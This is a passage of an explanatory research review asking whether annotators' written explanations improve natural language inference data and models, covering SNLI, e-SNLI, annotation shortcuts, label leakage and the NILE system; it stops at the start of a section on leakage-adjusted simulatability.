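# Do annotators' written explanations improve natural language inference data and models?

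## The inference task, its shortcuts and the uses of a written reason

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding what one short text, the premise, implies about another, the hypothesis. A person or model takes the premise as given and picks one of three labels: entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes the hypothesis false, and neutral if it leaves the matter open. Researchers collect large sets of these pairs to train and test language models. Since 2018, several groups have also asked annotators, the people who write or label the pairs, to explain in their own words why a label is right or why a model chose the wrong one. These explanations can serve different purposes, so whether they improve data or models is several separate questions.

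The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" follows from the premise "Two dogs are running through a field," so the label is entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may well be true, but the premise gives neither the dogs' age nor their purpose, so the label is neutral. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, since a dog cannot run and sit at the same time.

The two sentences contradict each other only if they describe the same scene, because other pets could be sitting on a couch while these dogs run. Much of the disagreement between annotators starts from small unstated assumptions like this one.

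### Three datasets

The example about dogs comes from the instructions for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, took photo captions as premises and showed them, without the photos, to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. For each caption, a worker wrote three new ones: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs this way, roughly a hundred times as many as any earlier dataset of the kind. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers each chose a label. A label with at least three of the five votes became the "gold" label, which counts as correct. About 98% of these pairs received a gold label, and 58% were unanimous.

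Captions describe concrete scenes and seldom involve time, belief or possibility. Williams, Nangia and Bowman therefore repeated the procedure in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) with premises from ten genres of American English, including telephone calls, government documents, travel guides and fiction. Their dataset, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs from 387 annotators.

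Five labels can be too few to establish the majority view when people disagree. For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 1,514 SNLI pairs and 1,599 MultiNLI pairs on which only three of the five original labels agreed. In the resulting dataset, ChaosNLI, the most common label changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. Because they selected only contested pairs, these changes amount to about 4% and 5% of the full development sets. In one pair, the premise has a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original majority called this entailment, but 93 of the 100 new annotators called it neutral. In another, the annotators split 50 to 50 over whether a person gliding with a huge parachute is "falling to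 safety".

The parachute pair looks like label variation, where different annotators choose different labels and each choice is defensible. An annotation error is a label that its own annotator or a careful reviewer would not defend. Vote counts do not reliably distinguish the two. Seven votes for entailment on the headphones pair could be mistakes, or they could come from people with a looser idea of what "follows" means. The obvious way to find out is to ask the annotators.

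### Why writing to order leaves shortcuts

In SNLI and MultiNLI, workers were given a label and wrote a hypothesis to fit it. A worker who has to invent many false captions soon finds recipes that fit nearly every photo. Saying that someone is sleeping contradicts almost any activity, and "nobody" contradicts almost any scene with people in it. To write a true caption, the worker can replace "dog" with "animal" and "beach" with "outdoors". To write one that might be true, the worker need only add an adjective or a purpose.

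Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found all these habits in the data. For every word and label they computed the pointwise mutual information, log [p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label))], which is high when the two occur together more often than by chance. "Outdoors" was a sign of entailment, and "nobody" and "sleeping" were signs of contradiction. Length also helped predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions primed the workers, since the sample answer for a true caption contained "animals" and "outdoors".

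Such a pattern is a shortcut (also called an "artifact" or "spurious correlation"), which predicts the label within a dataset without any inference. To measure how well shortcuts predict labels, researchers train a hypothesis-only model, which never receives the premise. With three labels in nearly equal numbers, this model should score about 33% if there were no shortcuts. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier this way, and it scored 67% on SNLI and 52 to 54% on MultiNLI.

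They then split the SNLI test set into pairs this classifier got right and pairs it got wrong. The best of three strong NLI models of the time scored 93.4% on the pairs the classifier got right and 72.7% on the others. The 72.7% is still far above chance, so the model was probably doing more than picking up on give-away words, but its overall score of 86.5% overstated its ability to do inference.

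A shortcut comes from the mixture of pairs and doesn't make any single pair wrong. A sleeping man is not inspecting a uniform, so "contradiction" is the correct label for that pair. Because the fault is in the mixture, it is hard to repair afterwards. If researchers delete every contradiction containing "no", the word remains in the other two classes and becomes a shortcut to those.

The problem also arises when language models write the hypotheses, so it isn't limited to bored or hurried people. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave the SNLI instructions to three language models instead of crowdworkers. A hypothesis-only model reached 72% on the human-written hypotheses and between 86 and 96% on the machine-written ones. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. Getting better NLI data therefore requires changing the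 task of writing a pair, and hiring a different writer may not be enough.

The issue persists in stronger models. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested eight recent language models on 368 new pairs that could not have been in their training data. Some pairs imitated MultiNLI's style and others avoided its best-known cues. With every noun deleted, the models kept 50 to 75% of their above-chance performance on the MultiNLI-style pairs, against 37 to 57% on the cue-free ones. When the deletion instead removed small words such as "not", which carry many of the cues, all seven models tested kept more of their performance on the cue-free pairs. Most of the new pairs had only one human check, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the direction was the same throughout. On intact cue-free pairs the same models scored 93 to 98%, so they can evidently draw the inference,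 but a MultiNLI score is not enough to tell whether they did.

### What counts as an explanation

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, treat an explanation as a person's answer to the question "Why does data point x have label y?" For NLI, the answer is usually either a highlight, which marks the words in the premise or hypothesis that matter for the label, or a free-text explanation, which is a sentence or two of ordinary prose. Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, show both for a premise about a blond child and the hypothesis "The child has brown hair". The highlight marks "blond" and "brown", and the free-text explanation is "The child would not have brown hair if he/she was blond."

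In that case the two marked words give nearly the whole reason, but marked words often can't. In an example from *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a race dog runs on a track in the premise and around his yard in the hypothesis. The annotator explains that a race track is not usually in someone's yard, a fact that appears in neither sentence and so can't be marked. Neutral pairs are harder still, because the label is justified by information missing from the premise. "Explanation" alone usually means the free-text kind. Models can write these too, so it is useful to distinguish human explanations from model-written ones.

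It also matters whether the person explaining a label chose it. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), which added explanations to all of SNLI, gave annotators the premise, the hypothesis and the label, and asked them to justify the label. An annotator who disagrees with the label still has to defend it, even when, as with the headphones pair, 93 people in 100 reject it. Wiegreffe and Marasović warn that an explanation from an unsure annotator is "at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess", and recommend collecting the label and explanation from the same person. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) did this, and uses "ecologically valid" to mean that people are explaining their own choice. Explanations of somebody else's label are close to useless for learning why people disagree, but they may work perfectly well for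 teaching a model the standard label.

### Where an explanation can enter

Annotators can give a reason as early as when they write the pair. The writers of Adversarial NLI, a dataset of pairs meant to fool a model, were asked for their reasons at this stage. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) prints several of these reasons beside the model's wrong answers. A writer who has to defend a label may write a better pair, even if no model ever receives the reason.

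Explanations can also be used in training. The usual method for NLI is fine-tuning, which changes the weights of an existing language model by training it further on examples of one task. Hase and Bansal describe training as a search for the weights θ that maximize p(Y | X, θ) · p(θ), where X is the input, Y is the output the model should produce, and p(θ) is a preference for some weights over others before any data are seen. An explanation can be included in the input, the output or this preference.

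- As part of Y, it is a training target: the model learns to produce an explanation along with the label, an arrangement called self-rationalization.
- As part of X, it is an extra input beside the premise and hypothesis.
- As an influence on p(θ), it steers the model towards certain evidence, for example through a penalty whenever the model gives little weight to words that an annotator highlighted.

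If a model uses explanations as input, a person or a model must write one for every new pair, and its wording may reveal the label. For example, a reader who has seen neither premise nor hypothesis can guess that the label is neutral from the e-SNLI explanation "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother". A model that benefits from this label leakage has in effect received a human's label, and Hase and Bansal caution against mistaking that for progress on the task.

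Large language models can also use explanations through in-context learning, in which a user places a few solved examples in the prompt and the model handles a new case without any change to its weights. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, study prompts in which each solved example comes with an explanation. The new pair has no explanation, so its label cannot leak in the same way. This method needs only a handful of explanations, whereas fine-tuning may use hundreds of thousands.

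Finally, researchers can simply read the explanations, which requires no model. Jiang and colleagues went through their annotators' explanations pair by pair and sorted the reasons why labels differed.

### Four things "improve" can mean

Better data can be harder or cleaner. Harder data contain more pairs that current models get wrong and whose labels a hypothesis-only model cannot guess. Cleaner data contain fewer annotation errors. A collection method could easily make data harder but less clean, since even a good model will get mislabelled pairs wrong.

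Higher accuracy is the most familiar sense of "improve", and it depends on the test. In out-of-domain testing, researchers score a model on data of a different kind from its training data. MultiNLI includes a mild version of this, since five of its ten genres appear only in the development and test sets. One model that Williams and colleagues trained on MultiNLI scored about 72% on both familiar and unfamiliar genres, but only 60.7% on SNLI's captions. The same design scored 86.7% on those captions when trained on SNLI. Gains are also harder to interpret when accuracy is already high. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) inspected 40 MultiNLI items on which the best model they tested was marked wrong, and found some room for interpretation in every one. A gain at that level may only mean closer agreement with a narrow majority of five annotators.

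A model that relies less on shortcuts may be less accurate on a test set that shares the training data's shortcuts. Any gain should appear on pairs where the shortcuts fail, such as those that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong.

Explanations can help researchers understand a model's errors even if no score changes. Accuracy measures how often a model fails, but not why. Williams, Thrush and Kiela had one expert tag 3,200 Adversarial NLI pairs by hand for the kinds of reasoning they require, such as reasoning about numbers, word order or outside facts. This took several hundred hours. An explanation written with the pair could supply part of that information by naming the step on which the label depends, provided that the annotator names the right step.

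## e-SNLI: half a million explanations added to an existing dataset

Camburu and colleagues collected explanations for the existing SNLI pairs, so nobody had to write new ones. In 2018 they hired 6,325 workers on Mechanical Turk, who wrote one explanation for each of 549,000 training pairs and three for each of the roughly 20,000 development and test pairs. The average worker wrote 86 explanations, with a standard deviation of 403, so a small group must have written far more than the rest. Wiegreffe and Marasović cite e-SNLI when they warn that a model can learn the habits of a few prolific annotators instead of the task. They use an average of 860, a misprint from one version of the e-SNLI paper, but the uneven spread gives some reason for concern even with the correct average of 86.

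### Highlighting first, then writing

With the gold label in view, each worker first highlighted the words that seemed essential for it and then wrote an explanation using them. What a worker had to highlight depended on the label:

- For entailment, at least one word in the premise.
- For contradiction, at least one word in the premise and one in the hypothesis.
- For neutral pairs, words in the hypothesis only.

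The rule for neutral pairs was a response to a common mistake that Camburu (2020) describes in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*. Annotators tended to pick out details of the premise that were missing from the hypothesis, but a neutral label depends on a detail in the hypothesis that the premise doesn't supply. The other two labels caused less confusion, because a contradiction usually holds in both directions, and for entailment people naturally write that a dog is an animal and seldom that an animal is a dog.

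Highlights were already a poor way to justify a neutral label, and the rule made this problem worse. In an example from Wiegreffe and Marasović, the premise is about a shirtless man in white shorts, the hypothesis is about a man in white shorts running on the sidewalk, and the highlight covers only the man running on the sidewalk.

Software in the worker's browser then rejected explanations that had fewer than three words or copied the premise or hypothesis. At least half of the highlighted words had to appear in the explanation with the same spelling. Camburu and colleagues did not require all of them, because that would have pushed people into writing ungrammatical sentences. The explanation also had to contain words that the worker had not highlighted, since a reason has to connect the important words and not just list them. The instructions asked for explanations that make sense on their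 own. For example, Camburu and colleagues preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to a bare remark that the people's sex is unknown, which a reader could follow only with the pair at hand.

CoS-E, a collection of explanations for commonsense questions, also asked workers to highlight words first but did not check that they reused those words in their explanations. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that one sentence about rivers flowing through valleys is the explanation for 529 different CoS-E questions, probably because a single worker kept pasting it. The e-SNLI form, which did check for reuse, would have blocked most of those submissions.

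### One example, and the template problem

In one published e-SNLI example, the premise describes a laughing child in a safety swing and a dark-haired woman standing behind her. The hypothesis is "A young mother is playing with her daughter in a swing", and the label is neutral. The worker could highlight only words in the hypothesis, where "mother" and "daughter" are the obvious candidates. The explanation, quoted earlier as an example of label leakage, is "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother". The premise also doesn't establish that the woman is young or that she is playing. The explanation omits these points, but Camburu and colleagues accepted a single good reason for neutral and contradictory pairs.

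Annotators in a hurry could fill in a template instead of explaining the label. For a neutral pair, they could write "Just because [entire premise] doesn't mean [entire hypothesis]", which is true of every neutral pair and so gives no reason specific to that one. Entailment and contradiction have their own templates, such as "[entire premise] implies [entire hypothesis]". Camburu and colleagues listed these templates, 56 by Wiegreffe and Marasović's count, and compared every explanation with them. They discarded any explanation that was fewer than ten single-character edits away from a filled-in template and had the pair explained again, which affected 11% of the dataset.

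The filter catches only near-exact copies. Suppose the worker had written "Just because a woman stands behind a child doesn't mean a young mother is playing with her daughter". This leaves out the colour of the swing and the woman's clothes, so it differs from the full template by much more than ten characters and would pass, although it only restates the two sentences.

Looser templates remained common. *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) lists the most frequent ones in the dataset for each label. Neutral explanations often take the form "Just because X, doesn't mean Y", and contradictions often follow "One cannot X and Y simultaneously". A model trained on e-SNLI reproduced these forms closely. Only 2.6% of its explanations for the SNLI test set contained neither a listed template nor a negation.

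Wiegreffe and Marasović argue that not every template is a defect. "Just because the woman is with a child doesn't mean she is its mother" follows a template, yet it identifies the missing fact. They suggest that NLI explanations may have a natural structure because the task is so regular, and that researchers should run pilot studies to look for it before asking for free text. If they find one, they can build it into the form that annotators fill in. This seems right for people, but the regularity is a problem for models, because a template that belongs to one label reveals the label even when its content is wrong.

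### Why entailment was the hardest label to explain

Camburu and colleagues estimated the quality of the explanations by grading a random sample of 1,000 by hand, each on a scale from 0 to 1. They found an overall error rate of 9.62%, with 19.55% for entailment, 9.38% for contradiction and 7.26% for neutral pairs. SNLI has nearly equal numbers of the three labels, so the overall rate should be close to the average of these three rates, which is 12.06%. The paper does not explain the gap, so the overall rate is best taken as roughly one in ten.

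Entailment explanations scored worst partly because they have to justify every part of the hypothesis that the premise doesn't already contain. An explanation that gives k of the n necessary reasons scores k/n. In one example, the premise describes three young men in hoods standing in a quiet street and facing the camera, and the hypothesis is "Three hood wearing people pose for a picture". The graders counted three necessary reasons, so a worker who only pointed out that men are people would earn a third of a point. Many workers stopped early because they had an incentive to keep their answers short.

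In many other entailment pairs, there is almost nothing to explain because the hypothesis is just the premise with a few words removed. Workers responded by repeating the sentence, which the graders counted as an error. Camburu concedes in the thesis that this isn't strictly an error, but holds that the worker could still have written an argument. The 19.55% error rate for entailment therefore includes both real omissions and answers that failed only under a stricter standard, so it doesn't show that annotators misunderstood entailment twice as often as the other labels.

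*e-ViL* (2021) provides some further evidence that these explanations are weaker. It reused e-SNLI's explanations for a version of the task in which the original photo replaces the caption as the premise. Before any filtering, it judged 36% of the explanations incorrect, with the highest share for entailment. Much of that 36% comes from the change of premise, since the workers explained the caption without seeing the photo.

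### Explanations from the hypothesis alone

A model that sees only the hypothesis can correctly predict about two-thirds of SNLI's labels. Camburu and colleagues tested whether the same shortcuts would also produce correct explanations. They trained two networks with the same kind of encoder on the hypothesis alone, one to generate an explanation and the other to predict the label. On the first 100 test pairs, the label network got 66 right, while the explanation network scored 6.83 out of 100, with partial credit as before. The researchers conclude that correct explanations are about ten times harder to produce from shortcuts than correct labels.

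That ratio exaggerates the difference, because blind guessing gets a third of the labels right and practically no explanations. A fairer comparison is with the joint model described below, which has both sentences. It predicted 80 of the same 100 labels correctly and produced the equivalent of about 28 correct explanations. Removing the premise therefore eliminates 14 of the 80 correct labels but about three-quarters of the correct explanations. This comparison still supports the conclusion that someone who checks explanations as well as labels will catch many cases in which a model got the label from a shortcut. It doesn't show that a model trained to write explanations will stop using shortcuts for its labels.

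### Training on labels and explanations together

For the main experiments Camburu and colleagues extended InferSent, an existing NLI model built from long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process a sentence word by word while carrying information forward. InferSent turns the premise into a list of numbers u and the hypothesis into a list v. It then combines them into one longer list,

f = [u, v, |u − v|, u ⊙ v],

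where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A small classifier predicts the label from f. Camburu and colleagues added a second LSTM, the decoder, which also receives f and generates an explanation one word at a time. The decoder starts from the label written out as a word. During training this is the gold label, and at test time it is whatever label the classifier predicted.

This is self-rationalization in an early form. The model learns both tasks at once by minimizing

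L_total = α · L_label + (1 − α) · L_explanation.

Each L is a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct output, and α sets the balance between them. The explanation loss is much larger than the label loss because it sums the losses of all the words in the explanation. Camburu and colleagues tried nine values of α from 0.1 to 0.9, along with four decoder sizes, and kept the combination with the highest label accuracy on the development set. This combination used α = 0.6 and reached 84.37%, compared with 84.30% for InferSent without explanations.

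The order reversed on the test set, where the joint model averaged 83.96% and plain InferSent 84.01% over five training runs with different random starting points, or seeds. The standard deviation was about a quarter of a point for both, so learning to explain made no measurable difference to accuracy.

Even with α = 0.6, the explanations probably had enough weight in training to change what the encoder learned, yet label accuracy did not change. The joint model had a perplexity of 10.58 on the test explanations, which corresponds to a loss of ln 10.58 ≈ 2.4 per word, or about 29 for a typical explanation of 12 words. A label to which the model gives a probability of 0.84 has a loss of only 0.17. After weighting, the explanation contributes about 12 to the total loss and the label about 0.1.

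Judging the generated explanations was harder. BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, measures how many short word sequences a text shares with reference texts. The joint model's explanations scored 22.40 against two of the human explanations for each pair, and the third human explanation scored 22.51 against the same two. Because the model's explanations were clearly worse than people's despite the similar scores, Camburu and colleagues graded its explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand. They counted only the 80 pairs that the model had labeled correctly, since an explanation for a wrong label cannot be right, and found that 34.68% of those explanations were correct.

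Other researchers have had the same difficulty. Abzianidze (2023) notes in *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* that papers using e-SNLI typically grade 50 to 100 explanations by hand, which is slow, hard to replicate and not very representative. With 80 graded explanations, the margin of error is around ten percentage points either way.

### Explaining before predicting

In the joint model, the classifier and the decoder share an encoder, but the decoder has no access to how the classifier reached its label. Camburu and colleagues therefore built a second kind of model that generates the explanation before predicting the label. One network generates an explanation from the premise and hypothesis, without any label, and a separately trained network predicts the label from the explanation alone. This is possible because the label can usually be inferred from an e-SNLI explanation. The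 second network reached 96.83% accuracy on human explanations.

They built two versions. One has nearly the same explanation generator as the joint model, and the other adds attention, which lets the decoder give more weight to particular words of the premise and hypothesis as it produces each word.

| Model | Label accuracy | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.01% | – |
| Label and explanation together | 83.96% | 34.68% |
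| Explanation first, without attention | 81.59% | 49.80% |
| Explanation first, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

Explaining first lowered accuracy by a little over two points but raised the share of correct explanations from 34.68% to 64.27%. The accuracies are averages over five seeds, while the explanation grades come from one run each and cover only pairs with a correct label. The rise is too large to be sampling error, but the new order is not the only possible cause. About half of the rise came with attention, which the joint model lacked. Camburu and colleagues also chose the joint model's settings for label accuracy, but chose the explain-first models' settings for how well they predicted the human explanations. A joint model with attention, selected in the same way as the explain-first models, might have closed much of the gap.

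The models differ on the pair about the men in hoods, whose gold label is entailment. The joint model predicted neutral, with an explanation that begins "Just because the men are in the middle of a street" and concludes that they are not necessarily posing. The explanation leaves out that they face the camera. The explain-first model without attention predicted entailment with the explanation "three young men are people", which scored 0.33. The version with attention produced an explanation that mentions the camera but is still neutral, on the grounds that facing a camera does not amount to posing for a picture. It also describes the men as in camouflage, which the premise does not mention. A careful person might also distinguish facing a camera from posing, so the pair may be a case of label variation.

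Camburu and colleagues argue that when an explain-first model gets a label right, we can be more confident that it did so for the right reasons. The label does depend on the explanation in this model, which is an advantage over the joint model, but a correct label can still follow from a bad explanation. For a premise about a doctor and her assistant looking through medical manuals and the hypothesis "A man is eating pb and j", the version without attention produced "One can not be looking and eating simultaneously". The graders gave this 0, since people can do both. The predicted label was still correct, and the form "One can not … simultaneously" points to contradiction whichever two verbs fill it. Even in the best model, more than a third of the explanations behind correct labels were wrong.

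The explanations can also conflict with one another. In *Make Up Your Mind!*, Camburu and colleagues searched for such conflicts in the explain-first model with attention. They took its explanation for a test pair and turned it into an opposing one by deleting "not" or moving the content into another label's template. A separate network, trained to generate a hypothesis from a premise and an explanation, then generated a new hypothesis that might elicit the opposing explanation. They ran the original model on the same premise with this new hypothesis and checked whether it produced exactly the opposing explanation.

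In one case, the premise has a man in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis that he is outside in the snow, the model predicted entailment because "Snowboarding is done outside". For the hypothesis "The guy is outside", it predicted contradiction because "Snowboarding is not done outside". The search found 540 distinct pairs of conflicting explanations from 9,824 test pairs. In a sample of 100, 82% of the new hypotheses were realistic, which leaves about 443 realistic conflicts, or 4.5% of the test set. The true number may well be higher, since the search counted only exact matches. However, the researchers found no conflicts in three manual searches, so the problem seldom appears in casual use.

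Explaining first again lowered accuracy in a stronger model. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, fine-tuned T5, a pretrained language model, and measured accuracies of 90.95% for labels alone, 90.81% for labels with explanations and 89.11% for explanations first. They also object to the explain-first design because a sensible explanation depends on the label it supports, so the generator must work out the label implicitly, although its training never includes one.

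### Whether the explanations helped the model learn

Camburu and colleagues also tested the joint model on two other NLI datasets without further training. On SICK-E, whose sentences are fairly similar to SNLI's, it scored 53.54% against 53.27% for plain InferSent. On MultiNLI it scored 57.16% against 57.00%. The standard deviations across seeds were about 1.5 points on SICK-E and half a point on MultiNLI, so both gains are well within the variation between training runs. The 2018 paper describes the improvements as very small. In the thesis, Camburu writes that they allow no conclusion about whether explanations help on other datasets.

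The explanations transferred badly to other datasets. Among the pairs the model labeled correctly in the first 100 of each test set, 30.64% of the explanations were correct on SICK-E and 1.92% on MultiNLI, the latter equivalent to one out of 52. Even the wrong explanations on SICK-E were usually true statements about the right subject, whereas most of those on MultiNLI were nonsense or off topic. The decoder was trained on explanations of photo captions and had a vocabulary of only about 12,000 words, which prepared it poorly for the government documents and telephone calls in MultiNLI. Label accuracy on MultiNLI was still far above chance, so the classifier had learned something that carried over but that the decoder's explanations did not express.

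The best evidence that explanations help comes from a test of the encoder, the part of the model that turns a sentence into numbers. A good encoder's output should be useful for other tasks, so researchers freeze the encoder and train a small classifier on its output for each new task. Camburu and colleagues used ten tasks, including classifying the sentiment of film reviews, identifying the type of a question and judging whether two sentences are paraphrases.

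Producing any text might improve the joint model's encoder, whatever the text contains, so Camburu and colleagues also trained a control. This was an autoencoder version of InferSent, whose decoder has to reproduce the premise and the hypothesis instead of an explanation. Compared with plain InferSent, the autoencoder was significantly worse on six tasks and better on two. The version trained on explanations was significantly better on four tasks and worse on one. They conclude that explanations help the model learn better sentence representations overall.

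The control supports part of this. Reproducing the input damaged the encoder, while explaining the label did not, so the content of the generated text matters. But the gains from explanations were small. Accuracy at judging whether a phrase expresses a positive or negative opinion rose from 88.46% to 88.78%. On paraphrases, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed paraphrases and false alarms, rose from 82.74 to 83.24. The other two significant gains were 0.003 and 0.02 in a correlation with human judgments of similarity, and the one significant loss was 0.32 points of accuracy. The autoencoder's two gains, on question types and paraphrases, each exceeded one point, so improvements of this size on single tasks can occur without explanations.

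The comparison also favored explanations, because Camburu and colleagues tuned α and the decoder size for the explanation model and then used the same settings for the autoencoder. A stricter control would have trained the decoder on real e-SNLI explanations shuffled among pairs with the same label. The text would then have had the same style and templates but the wrong content, so any remaining advantage of the true explanations would have come from the reasons in them.

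Training on half a million explanations did not make these models more accurate on SNLI, and any gain on other NLI datasets was too small to distinguish from chance. The encoder improved by fractions of a point on a few tasks. These results are weak support for the claim that explanations help models learn, at least for LSTMs that already have 549,000 labels. Camburu and colleagues introduced the dataset partly to reduce models' reliance on shortcuts, but they did not score the joint model separately on the pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. Its average could have stayed the same because a gain on those pairs was cancelled by an equal loss on the easy ones.

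## Whether an explanation informs a model or gives away the label

The classifier that Camburu and colleagues built for their explain-first models got 96.83% of labels right from the human explanations alone, while InferSent got 84.01% right from the premise and hypothesis. An explanation can predict the label better than the premise and hypothesis do because the annotator who wrote it already knew the label.

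### Labels in the wording

Two e-SNLI explanations show how wording can give away the label. In one pair, a couple walks hand in hand in the premise and sits on a bench in the hypothesis, and the annotator objects that they cannot walk and sit at the same time. In the other, a man poses in front of an advertisement, the hypothesis adds that the advertisement is for beer, and the annotator writes, "Not all advertisements are ad for beer". If invented words replace the content, "The blick cannot be florping and zanding at the same time" still points to contradiction, and "Not all blicks are for zand" still points to neutral. A classifier can learn both patterns without learning anything about couples or beer.

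Some explanations don't reveal the label. Camburu and colleagues point out that "A woman is a person" explains both why a woman being in the park entails that a person is there and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". An annotator could also explain the contradiction by writing that there cannot be no person in the park if a woman is there, which reveals the label. The 96.83% suggests that most annotators chose wording that reveals the label.

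Annotators can leak the label without being careless, because it is hard to explain why two statements conflict without indicating that they do. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimate that about 97% of e-SNLI's human explanations leak the label, but they don't regard leakage as a sign of a bad explanation. Crowdworkers who rated a mixture of human and model-written SNLI explanations from 1 to 5 gave slightly higher ratings to those that leaked (3.21 on average, against 3.02 for the rest).

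Adding such explanations to a model's input can raise its accuracy a great deal. Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, fine-tuned four fairly small language models, including BERT and RoBERTa, using 840 e-SNLI pairs. Human explanations raised average accuracy by about 29 points. Explanations written by larger models, which were told not to hint at the label, raised it by 8 to 19 points. But the larger models' prompt included the correct label, so even this smaller gain depends on knowing the answer beforehand.

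Dhaini and colleagues also tried randomly chosen explanations, which worked less well than the real ones, and concluded that the content of an explanation matters. That test can't separate the effect of content from that of label leakage, because about two-thirds of random explanations come from pairs with a different label, so their wording points to the wrong answer. A better test would swap explanations only between pairs with the same label.

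In the same study, three large models not trained on explanations gained about 15 points from human explanations but lost 7 to 16 points from model-written ones. Even an explanation written with access to the label can therefore mislead a model if its wording doesn't give the label away.

### One explanation for every label

Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, tried to design a system in which wording alone would not be enough. NILE works in three steps:

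1. Kumar and Talukdar fine-tune three copies of GPT-2, a text-generating language model, each on human explanations for only one of the labels.
2. For a new pair, each copy generates an explanation for its own label, whether or not that label is correct.
3. A classifier built on RoBERTa gives each label a score based on these explanations, and the label with the highest score wins.

In one example, the premise describes two women embracing while holding takeaway packages, and the hypothesis says they are sisters hugging goodbye after lunch. The entailment explanation is "Sisters are women", which is true but doesn't show that these women are sisters. The contradiction explanation is that the women cannot be embracing if they are hugging goodbye, which is absurd. The neutral explanation is "Two women embracing does not imply they are sisters hugging goodbye", and neutral is the correct label.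 Since every pair comes with one explanation for each label, a model can no longer tell which label is correct from the form of the explanation.

Kumar and Talukdar built this system partly because of an objection, which Wiegreffe and colleagues also raise, that a generator that writes the explanation first must already have inferred the label. Kumar and Talukdar add that the generator can then pass on the label through the form of the sentence, and the second network only has to recognize that form.

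Kumar and Talukdar compared several versions of NILE with a label-only baseline, a RoBERTa classifier that receives only the premise and hypothesis. They also rebuilt the explain-first model with the same newer components. They trained all the systems on SNLI, so the MultiNLI column shows how well each one transfers to other kinds of text.

| System | SNLI test | MultiNLI development |
|---|---|---|
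| Label only | 91.49% | 79.29% |
| NILE, classifier receives the pair and the explanations | 90.73–90.91% | 72.91–72.94% |
| NILE, classifier receives only the explanations | 84.13–88.11% | 54.95–61.33% |
| Explain first, rebuilt | 86.22% | 56.11% |

The ranges cover different ways of combining the explanations, none of which was more accurate than the label-only baseline. NILE's main version scored less than a point below the baseline on SNLI but more than six points below it on MultiNLI, so requiring the classifier to use explanations made it less accurate on unfamiliar text.

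NILE's explanations were no better than the baseline's either. Kumar and Talukdar paired each of the baseline's predictions with the explanation that GPT-2 had generated for the predicted label. Five annotators judged an average of 81.4 of the baseline's first 100 SNLI explanations correct, compared with 81.4 and 82.4 for the two versions of NILE. NILE's advantage, if it has one, is that its label depends on the explanations.

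That dependence needs testing, because the classifier also receives the premise and hypothesis. It could use each explanation's form to identify which of the three labels it goes with, ignore its content, and choose a label from the premise and hypothesis alone.

Kumar and Talukdar tested whether explanations were giving away the label by replacing each one with a random explanation for the same label from another pair. The 2025 experiment did not include this kind of swap. In an early version of NILE, the swap lowered accuracy on the development set only from 91.6% to 88.1%, so the classifier was mostly using the explanations to identify the label. Kumar and Talukdar then added mismatched explanations to the training data and trained the classifier to score them below the real ones. With this training, the same swap reduced accuracy from 91.3% to 35.3%, which is close to chance.

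The swap shows that the early version largely ignored what its explanations said about the pair. A more obvious test, which removed the premise and hypothesis and kept only the explanations, would have been misleading. The early version scored 69.4% on that test and the corrected version 46.1%, which would suggest that the early version depends more on its explanations.

The corrected classifier needs explanations that fit the pair, but its predictions may not depend on whether they are good reasons. A random explanation is usually about a different subject, so the classifier could reject it because it mentions a dog when the pair is about a swimmer. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that their correction leaves room for other biases. A harder test would use bad explanations about the right subject, such as "A propeller is a type of ball", which NILE generated for a pair about a child and a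 plane.

### Measuring help separately from leakage

Hase and colleagues accept that explanations leak the label and try to adjust for it. They measure how much an explanation helps an observer, normally another model and in their case T5, predict a model's output. A good explanation should help the observer even when the output is wrong. When they score human explanations, the observer predicts the label that the person was explaining.

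For each item i, the observer makes three predictions, and each receives a 1 if it is right and a 0 if it is wrong:

- aᵢ is the result with the input and the explanation.
- bᵢ is the result with the input alone.
- kᵢ is the result with the explanation alone, so kᵢ = 1 means that the explanation leaks.

The difference aᵢ − bᵢ is 1 if the explanation turned a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it did the opposite, and 0 if it made no difference. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) averages this difference within each group and then gives the two groups equal weight:

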